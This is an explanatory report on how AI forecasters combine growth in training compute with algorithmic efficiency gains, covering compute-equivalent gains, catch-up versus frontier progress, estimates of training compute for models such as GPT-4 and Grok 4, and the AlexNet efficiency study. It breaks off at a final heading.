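# How AI forecasters read algorithmic efficiency gains and compute trends

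## How forecasters combine compute and efficiency

AI models improve for two reasons that forecasters can quantify. Developers train each generation with more computation, and every year they find ways to reach a given level of performance with less of it. To project what AI systems will be able to do in five or ten years, a forecaster usually estimates a growth rate for each trend, multiplies the two rates, and works out what a model trained with the resulting amount of effective computation could do. Growth in computation is reasonably well documented, but growth in efficiency is not. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites efficiency estimates from 3× to 60× a year. A good part of the disagreement over how fast AI will advance is about which of these estimates to believe and what they measure.

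### Compute, training and scores

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns from very large amounts of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. Post-training covers the later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. Running the finished model is called inference, and the compute it uses does not count as training compute.

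Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, called the "teacher". DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute, according to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models. That figure overstates the saving, because researchers normally count only the FLOP spent on the small model and leave out the FLOP spent on the teacher.

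Forecasters also need to measure performance. They use loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Leading models reach the top of a benchmark's scale within months or a few years, and once every new model scores near 100%, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, fitted so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores about 50% on it. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

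METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a different measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Time horizons correlate fairly well with capability scores. In Ho and colleagues' data, a linear fit of the logarithm of the time horizon against capability score had an R² of 0.85.

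### A better method as a sideways shift

Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model at several sizes and plots capability against training compute, with each step along the compute axis a factor of ten. The points lie roughly on a rising line, called the scaling curve. If the vertical axis shows loss instead of capability, the line slopes down.

When the developer finds a better method, the line moves to the left because the same performance now takes less compute. The size of that move is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure it. A researcher trains a model the old way with compute C and records its performance, then applies the new technique to a model trained with the same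 C and records the better result. The researcher then estimates C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match that result. The gain is C′/C, which is 5 in the paper's toy example.

In symbols, Ho and colleagues write capability as

capability = k · log(training compute) + b

where k is the steepness of the line and b the quality of the method. If a new method raises b by Δb, the old method can make up the difference only by multiplying its compute by exp(Δb/k). The steepness therefore sits in an exponent, and small errors in it do a lot of damage. Halve k while leaving Δb alone, and a 5× gain becomes a 25× gain.

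The gain also depends on what the developer measures. Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences, at more than 3,900× on following instructions and more than 130× on some other language benchmarks, with no gain on many. The level of performance matters too. Anson Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that in image recognition, the estimated time for the required compute to halve can differ by a factor of ten depending on the accuracy threshold. Ho also notes that one can compare the methods of 2020 and 2024 by how much more compute the 2020 methods need to match a 2024 model, or by how much less the 2024 methods need to match a 2020 model. People often treat these as the same number, but they may differ.

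If the two lines are parallel, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with compute, so the improvement is scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example: a method worth 2× at 10¹⁵ FLOP might be worth 1,000× at 10²⁵, whereas a scale-independent method would still be worth 2×. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives real examples of both kinds. Layer normalisation speeds up training in small and large networks alike, while multi-query attention, which saves memory, helps small models little and large ones a good deal.

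Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Many sources call all of it "algorithmic progress", though strictly that term covers only the algorithms. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter calls the term a bit of a misnomer, because better data may account for most of the gain.

### Multiplying the two trends

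Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over some reference method. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early calculation of this kind at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier fell 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

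With rounder and more recent figures, suppose training compute grows 5× a year, roughly the recent trend, and efficiency grows 3× a year, a much-cited estimate for pre-training. A developer who used 10²⁵ FLOP last year uses 5 × 10²⁵ this year, and each FLOP achieves as much as three did before. Matching the new model with last year's methods would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so effective compute has grown 15×. After two years it has grown 225×, with 25× from compute and 9× from efficiency. Ryan Greenblatt uses the same 15× yearly figure in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, where he writes it as about 1.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

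Forecasters like orders of magnitude because they can add them instead of multiplying factors. In the example, the 5× growth in compute is 0.70 orders of magnitude and the 3× growth in efficiency is 0.48, for a total of 1.18. On this scale, compute supplies about 60% of the growth and efficiency about 40%.

Other writers prefer the halving time, the period in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half. To turn a halving time into a yearly factor, divide 12 by the number of months and raise 2 to that power. A halving time of 8 months gives 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8× a year. The conversions for the rates that come up most often are these:

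| Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Halving time | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.8× | 0.45 | 8 months | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| 16× | 1.20 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 60× | 1.78 | 2 months | 1.7 years |

Halving times make the estimates look closer together than they are. Over three years, the compute requirement falls by a factor of about 260,000 if it halves every two months, and by a factor of about 23 if it halves every eight months.

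### Catch-up and frontier progress

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of efficiency progress, which this report has so far treated as one. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute.

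In principle, forecasters can measure catch-up from public records, using release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates to track the least compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Frontier progress is harder to measure. To know how much of today's best model's capability comes from better methods, forecasters would need to know how well the old method would have performed at today's scale. Nobody runs that experiment, because no company spends a frontier budget on a method it has abandoned.

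Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but they dropped the question because the answer can't be observed. They noted that one could recruit clever physicists and mathematicians who knew nothing of modern machine learning and keep its results from them, but that this would be very expensive. Instead, they imagined 2012 models scaled up with more compute, parameters and data, plus some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The usual way to estimate how such models would perform is to train old-style models at several small sizes, fit a scaling curve, and extend it to sizes that nobody has tried.

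The measured rate of catch-up progress can be higher or lower than the rate at the frontier. It can be higher because a follower can distil an existing model and knows from the start that the capability is achievable. A developer whose largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to match it with less compute, but not to get a better model from the same 10²⁵ FLOP. The catch-up rate can also be lower, because it covers only progress made after a capability exists and omits the progress that made it possible. For example, it omits the efficiency gain between DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play video games, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Hernandez and Brown guessed that simply scaling up DQN to play Go at AlphaGo's level might have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

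Which rate matters depends on the question. The catch-up rate determines how soon many more developers can afford a dangerous capability. *The Closing Window* warns that rules based on monitoring compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were one day enough to train a model with that capability. The rate of frontier progress determines how good the best models get and how soon they might take over AI research. A forecaster who multiplies a catch-up rate of 20× or 60× by the growth in compute implicitly assumes that catch-up and frontier progress happen at the same rate.

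### Who takes part, and what divides them

The field is small. Epoch AI supplies most of the data and several of the main estimates. MIT's FutureTech research group has run controlled experiments on individual improvements. Many forecasters use METR's time horizons as the capability to predict, and the AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario AI 2027, builds timeline models. Forethought studies what happens if AI systems automate AI research. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) approaches the subject through proposals to limit training runs. Much of the debate takes place on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum, where researchers post summaries of their papers, such as the MIT group's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, and other writers, some with no institutional affiliation, scrutinize the numbers.

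These groups also draw on one another's work. MIRI's catch-up estimate relies on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and the MIT group also took its trend for the largest training runs from Epoch AI. Agreement between their results is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between teams that had gathered their own data.

Forecasters disagree about how large the efficiency gains are. The essay for Epoch AI gathers estimates with error bars ranging from about 1.1× to 300× a year. In the worked example above, replacing 3× with 60× raises the growth of effective compute from 15× to 300× a year and cuts compute's share of that growth from about 60% to 28%. Similar estimates don't settle the question either, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from the LessWrong discussion, lists three sources with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½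 months and argues that they are "three totally different stories", two about training efficiency and one about inference efficiency.

Forecasters also disagree about whether efficiency would keep improving if compute stopped growing. If the 3× yearly efficiency gain in the worked example is independent of compute, effective compute would still triple every year with training compute held fixed, and a tenfold gain would take about 25 months instead of 10. If the efficiency gain was largely a by-product of scaling, most of it would end when compute stopped growing.

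These cases are hard to separate in the historical data because compute grew as methods improved. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT (2025) suggest that much of what earlier studies recorded as progress over time was the effect of growing compute on a few scale-dependent improvements. Forethought interprets their results to mean that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with the actual growth in compute, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) raise a similar concern, using a model in which investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress.

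Such a model assumes that a software intelligence explosion cannot happen. In such an explosion, automated research on software would drive self-accelerating progress with no growth in computing hardware. Forethought does not think scale-dependence settles whether this could happen. Past progress at fixed compute looks slower after accounting for scale-dependence, which counts against an explosion. But if each new level of compute allows improvements that did not work before, past progress is also a poorer guide to what automated researchers would find at 10²⁷ or 10³² FLOP, and they might find a great deal.

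## Records of training compute

The leading developers rarely publish how much compute a model took, so most of the figures that forecasters use are outsiders' estimates.

### Estimating a training run from outside

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) uses two methods. One is to count the operations. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so the total is three times two:

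training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. OpenAI usually assumed 33%. The paper on AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, reported five to six days of training on two gaming chips, which implies about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 33% utilisation. Counting the operations gives a figure only 7% lower.

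OpenAI never published the compute for GPT-4, so the hardware method has to rely on leaks. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, the research firm SemiAnalysis obtained data suggesting that OpenAI trained the model on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. At one-third utilisation, the run comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

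OpenAI aimed for estimates that were accurate within a factor of 2 or 3. The uncertainty is often larger for more recent closed models. Epoch AI put GPT-4o between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and OpenAI's video generator Sora Turbo between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, based on company comments that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "Speculative". For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it imputed the compute from benchmark scores. An estimate made this way may be good enough for a chart of compute, but it can't be used to measure efficiency because it already assumes how much performance a given amount of compute produces.

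Errors of this size have little effect on a trend line that spans a factor of 10,000, but they matter much more when comparing two models released a few months apart.

The training compute figure usually given for a model covers only the final training run. It leaves out experiments, and Epoch AI concluded from press reports that these used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

### The 3.4-month doubling and its readers

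OpenAI's *AI and compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, in 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years. OpenAI attributed most of the new growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end in the short term.

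AI Impacts, a project that researches AI forecasting, published two guest posts in reply. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. Compute per run was growing tenfold a year, while the cost of a unit of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment, about the whole yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, could stay on the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could stay on it for five or six years by spending 1% of GDP, as it did on the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add three or four more years, so Carey put the outer limit at ten years.

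Carey also estimated the compute needed to simulate a childhood by multiplying eighteen years by 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, a median estimate for simulating a human brain. The trend would pass that amount within about 3.5 years. He reasoned that an AI with that much compute might match an adult if its learning algorithm were as efficient as the brain's. The estimates he drew on ranged widely, from an amount AI experiments had already passed to one far out of reach.

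Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the data. He argued that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated how much each unit of it achieved, because the progress they had seen was the same either way. They had also overestimated how long the growth could last. When research spending rises rapidly in other fields, such as drug development, observers nearly always take it as a bad sign for future progress, and Garfinkel saw no reason to treat AI differently without a clear argument. He thought estimates of the brain's computing power, like Carey's, might provide that argument, but only if having the compute were nearly enough to produce the capability, and he doubted that anyone could show this.

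By 2021, training compute had clearly fallen below the trend. A LessWrong post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added recent large models to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

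The comments under the post discuss three estimates of the training compute for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, which differ by up to a factor of 40. An earlier calculation had given 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have put the trend roughly on track. It was based on a reading of DeepMind's blog post in which 600 agents each trained on 16 chips for 14 days. The LessWrong author used the later *Nature* paper, with 12 agents and 44 days, and got 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Another commenter then objected that this confused single chips with boards of several chips, and that the right answer was 6 × 10²² FLOP.

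Later data support the post's claim of a slowdown, though not of a standstill. In 2024 Epoch AI studied models that were among the ten largest when released and found strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018. The estimated size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which spent most of their compute on simulated games. The best fit after the break is 3.3× a year with these two systems and 4.2× without them. OpenAI's line ended on AlphaGo Zero, so anyone who measured later progress from that point started from an outlier. Epoch AI suggests that before 2018 researchers were catching up with existing hardware, and that runs above about 10²² FLOP then required large dedicated clusters, but it isn't confident in this explanation.

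To check a 4× yearly growth trend, Epoch AI extended it from GPT-3 in May 2020. The trend gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ by Google's Gemini Ultra that December. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. Tenfold yearly growth from AlphaGo Zero would have put the largest run of March 2023 at about 4 × 10²⁸, about 2,000 times too high. The check is a limited test of forecasting because Epoch AI chose the growth rate after seeing the later models. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have had to allow for anything from 3× to 7× a year.

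Training spending never reached Carey's ceilings, which he had presented only as upper bounds. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at around $500 million, a fortieth of what he thought a company might pay. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of his simulated childhood, so compute reached that level about three years later than the 2018 trend implied. Garfinkel was right that such growth could not last, but the disappointment he expected to follow has been less evident, since GPT-3 and GPT-4 both came out after the slowdown.

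### The trends in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, gives the current growth rates for training compute, chip sales and chip prices. The table also includes rates that Epoch AI reports elsewhere.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
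| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× | 2.1 years |

Spending grows 3.5× a year and chips improve 1.49× a year, which together would multiply compute by about 5.2 a year, close to the measured trend. Higher spending therefore accounts for most of the growth, and better chips for a smaller part.

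The chip figures have risen less steadily than yearly rates suggest. Sales of computing power grew about 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip, and have grown 2.5× a year since. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth has slowed further since then, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

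The 5× figure for training compute, which Epoch AI gives with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, depends mostly on older models. Grok 4 is still the largest run in Epoch AI's records. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay from May 2026, notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list that runs to 3 December 2026, has no training-compute estimate for any 2026 model. If the trend has held, the largest run by November 2026 should have taken about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight or nine times as much as Grok 4, but nobody outside the companies can say whether any run did.

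### How training runs can outgrow chip sales

Training runs have grown 5× a year, while the supply of new computing power has grown only 2.5× a year (first and fourth rows of the table). This has been possible because a training run uses a small share of the world's chips for part of a year, and developers have been able to use a larger share for longer. Training runs can't keep growing 5× a year for long if supply grows only 2.5×.

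The leading companies hold a growing share of the chips. The *Frontier labs* essay estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, growing about 4× a year. The world's total stock roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together still held only 15–20% of the chips in operation at the end of that year, and the five developers with the most chips probably held less than half.

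Developers have also lengthened their training runs, to which Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If a company's stock of chips grows 4× a year and the length of its runs grows 1.4× a year, the compute per run can grow 5.6× a year without using a larger fraction of its chips.

Neither source of growth can last. The essay works through an example in which the top two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

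The useful length of a training run is also limited because chips and algorithms keep improving. A developer with a fixed deadline can start now, or wait for better chips and algorithms and train for less time. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the best run length is 1/g. Epoch AI assumes software progress of 3× a year and hardware progress of 1.35×, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), about 1.4 a year, and 1/g is 8.6 months. At the current pace, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

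The disputed efficiency figure therefore also affects the compute forecast. If software improved 10× a year instead of 3×, the longest sensible run would be under five months by the same formula. The formula also assumes that a run keeps the chips and methods it started with, but Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through, which would weaken the case for waiting.

Once the leading companies' share stops growing, quadrupling their compute each year would require the world's spending on chips and data centres to more than double each year. The essay puts that spending at close to $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and the chips would keep improving, so the essay does not predict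 that compute growth will stop suddenly.

It is less clear whether money will run short sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on reserves. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which used Anthropic as a test case, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing 4× a year in November 2026, and OpenAI's 3×.

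### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5, released in August, very likely broke this pattern and used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February.

Epoch AI explains that until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods then made extra post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $2 million of post-training and $20 million of pre-training could now match one that had needed $200 million of pre-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

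The new methods let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply them to a model of GPT-4.5's size because that would have taken more experiments and post-training data than it had time for while Anthropic was ahead in coding. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Some observers took this as a break in the trend. News outlets had already declared the end of scaling in headlines in late 2024, and GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI found it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and saw that as "a big disaster".

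A Substack post, *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tested whether pre-training had stopped yielding gains. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the post used them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute when methods barely change. It then used that trend to estimate how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be, and GPT-4.5 did at least that well. The test applies one company's scaling curve to another company's models, but the result is evidence against the idea that those gains had collapsed.

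If returns held up, a shortage of chips is a better explanation for the pause. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the next step in the GPT series, would need at least 200,000 of them and probably more. That would have tied up about half the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and for serving customers. He did not expect a new pre-training run of that size before 2027. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, also thought pre-training was only on hold until the easy gains from reasoning methods ran out. Epoch AI expected that to happen soon, since post-training could not keep growing at its 2025 pace for much more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

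OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. There is no published estimate of its training compute, so the prediction remains untested. A chip shortage would now be a weaker explanation for falling short of the 5× trend. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At one-third utilisation, it could deliver nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, about the amount needed to stay on the trend.

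The episode also showed that the 5× figure describes the models that use the most compute, which are not always the best models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, which is growth of under 1.6× a year. Yet the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster who explains that rise with 5× growth in training compute overestimates the compute behind most of the best models, and will underestimate how much of the rise came from better methods, better data or more compute at inference.

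## Reproducing old models with less compute

Researchers can separate the effect of better methods from that of growing compute by fixing an old result and finding the least compute that later methods need to match it. The fall in that compute over time gives a catch-up rate. Researchers know roughly how much compute the old model took to train, so they don't have to guess how an outdated method would perform at today's scale.

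### AlexNet with 44 times less compute

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs, as a fixed target. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained 15 well-known image classifiers, mostly from existing open-source code, and recorded how many passes through the photographs each needed to reach that accuracy. They multiplied the number of passes by the number of photographs and the operations per photograph to get the compute.

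The least compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means it halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, taken as a doubling of compute per dollar every two years, would have made the same training run 11 times cheaper. Some of the saving came from needing fewer passes and some from cheaper passes:

| Model | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
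| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet's passes cost over two and a half times as much as AlexNet's, but it needed only an eleventh as many.

Small choices in training changed these figures a lot. The learning rate sets how far a model adjusts its parameters at each step, and the standard recipe cut it tenfold at fixed points. Many models reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st pass, when the first cut took effect. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, which often raised the measured saving by a factor of 2 to 4. At a 16-month halving time, that equals 16 to 32 months of progress. The starting point is uncertain too. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there,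 the total saving would have been 30×.

Hernandez and Brown still thought 44× was more likely too low than too high. They had done little to tune the later models to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly, and counting operations leaves out the gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping the chips busier.

### Easy and hard targets

The measured saving also depends on which old result the researchers pick. In this invented example, the largest affordable training run grows from 100 units of compute to 10,000 while the field moves from an old method to a new one.

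| Target accuracy | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 2× |
| 80% | 10,000 | 100 | 100× |
| 90% | Out of reach at any scale | 1,000 | No finite number |

The two methods are the same in every row, but how much the new one seems to matter depends on the percentage. At 60%, it saves a factor of 2, which looks minor beside the 100-fold growth in compute. At 80%, the saving equals all of that growth. At 90%, better methods seem to explain everything, because the old method can't reach that level with any amount of compute.

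Epoch AI made this objection to the 2020 study. The supporting calculation comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which measured accuracy by a model's first guess only. It estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, just below AlexNet's 63%. The estimate fell to 6.7 months at 80%, 5.4 months at 84%, and 0.67 months, or about 20 days, at 88%.

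Hernandez and Brown worried about the same problem, so they repeated their measurement with a harder target, matching the accuracy of the later model ResNet-50. The compute needed fell tenfold in four years and halved every 17 months, almost the same rate as before. This is consistent with Erdil and Besiroglu, whose halving times also change little between 60% and 80% accuracy. The method is therefore fairly stable for targets well below the best accuracy of the time, about 87% for models trained without extra data, but their estimates show that it is nearly useless close to that level.

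The choice of target explains less of the remaining disagreement than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest. Their statistical estimate for image classification is nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They attribute the gap between 9 and 16 months partly to AlexNet being an easy target, but they estimate 7.7 months for a target that easy. They also point to faster software libraries, which they think the 2020 method missed. But they estimated compute mainly from a model's design, the size of its dataset and the number of passes, and a faster library changes none of these. Most of the gap probably comes from other differences in data and method.

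### How forum readers used the 44×

OpenAI's announcement said that on AI tasks with heavy recent investment, "algorithmic progress has yielded more gains than classical hardware efficiency". Some readers went further and concluded that algorithms now mattered more than compute. *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a LessWrong post from June 2023, put the doubling time at nine months for algorithmic efficiency and ten months for the compute of the largest models. It added that language models were probably improving even faster. DeepMind's Chinchilla result, which showed that developers should train smaller models on more text, seemed to provide at least a 4× gain by itself.

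The announcement compares algorithms with Moore's law, which describes the price of compute. Developers also spent far more money, so total compute grew far faster than efficiency. The post compares algorithms with total compute, but its ten-month doubling time for compute is only 2.3× a year, less than half the 5× that Epoch AI now reports for frontier language models since 2020. At 5×, compute was growing faster than even the nine-month estimate for algorithms, which is 2.5× a year. The post's conclusion could still hold if methods for language models improved much faster than methods for images, but the only evidence it gives for that is a rough impression.

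Other readers objected that one image task can't establish a general rate of progress. One critic on LessWrong compared the result to compressing the same picture with a better program each year and calling the smaller file general progress in software. Hernandez and Brown had only a few other examples. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years. It fell 8-fold in about a year in Go and 5-fold within months in the video game Dota 2, but in each game a single research group was mostly improving its own system. Researchers had spent heavily on all these tasks and agreed that progress on them was large, so the results probably overstate the typical rate. But most of the techniques behind the 44× gain were not specific to images, and Hernandez and Brown thought similar tasks would show similar rates. They were much less sure about tasks such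 as reasoning. Forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra in 2020, still used the figure in forecasts of AI in general.

A comment under the 2023 post objects that the comparison does not show what caused the progress. Researchers find better methods by running many experiments, which cheap compute makes possible. If compute had stayed expensive, the commenter argues, most of the discoveries would not have happened, or would have appeared in papers that nobody noticed because their tests were so small. The comparison counts only hardware's effect on how fast the finished algorithm runs, so it gives a lower bound on hardware's share of the progress.

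The commenter disputes the claim that algorithms independently supplied half of all progress. If they had, the field would have carried on at half speed even if computers had stopped improving around 2011, when a new high-end graphics card had 3 GB of memory. It would eventually have trained GPT-4 on 2011 chips, which the commenter finds absurd.

EfficientNet, the model that raised Hernandez and Brown's estimate of the saving from 25× to 44×, was designed largely through architecture search, in which a computer tests many candidate designs. The 44× figure includes only the compute for the final training run, not for the search.

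One commenter replied to the post that research needs many small runs rather than one large one, and that the usual proposals to restrict AI chips would not affect small runs. Another pointed out that a tax on all training hardware would affect them. The LessWrong thread *Implementing old methods more vigorously is more or less exactly what got modern deep learning started*, however, includes a thought experiment in which researchers in 2008 with today's computers would still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, because thinking up experiments, writing the code and analysing the results takes longer than waiting for the runs. Given the recipe for a small GPT model, they could probably have built one in under a year on 2008 chips.

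Nobody can run either thought experiment, and both could be right. If progress needs both plentiful compute and years of work, there is no correct way to say how much of it came from each. Forecasters can therefore use the measured rate as a guide only while compute keeps growing.

### GPT-2 for $73

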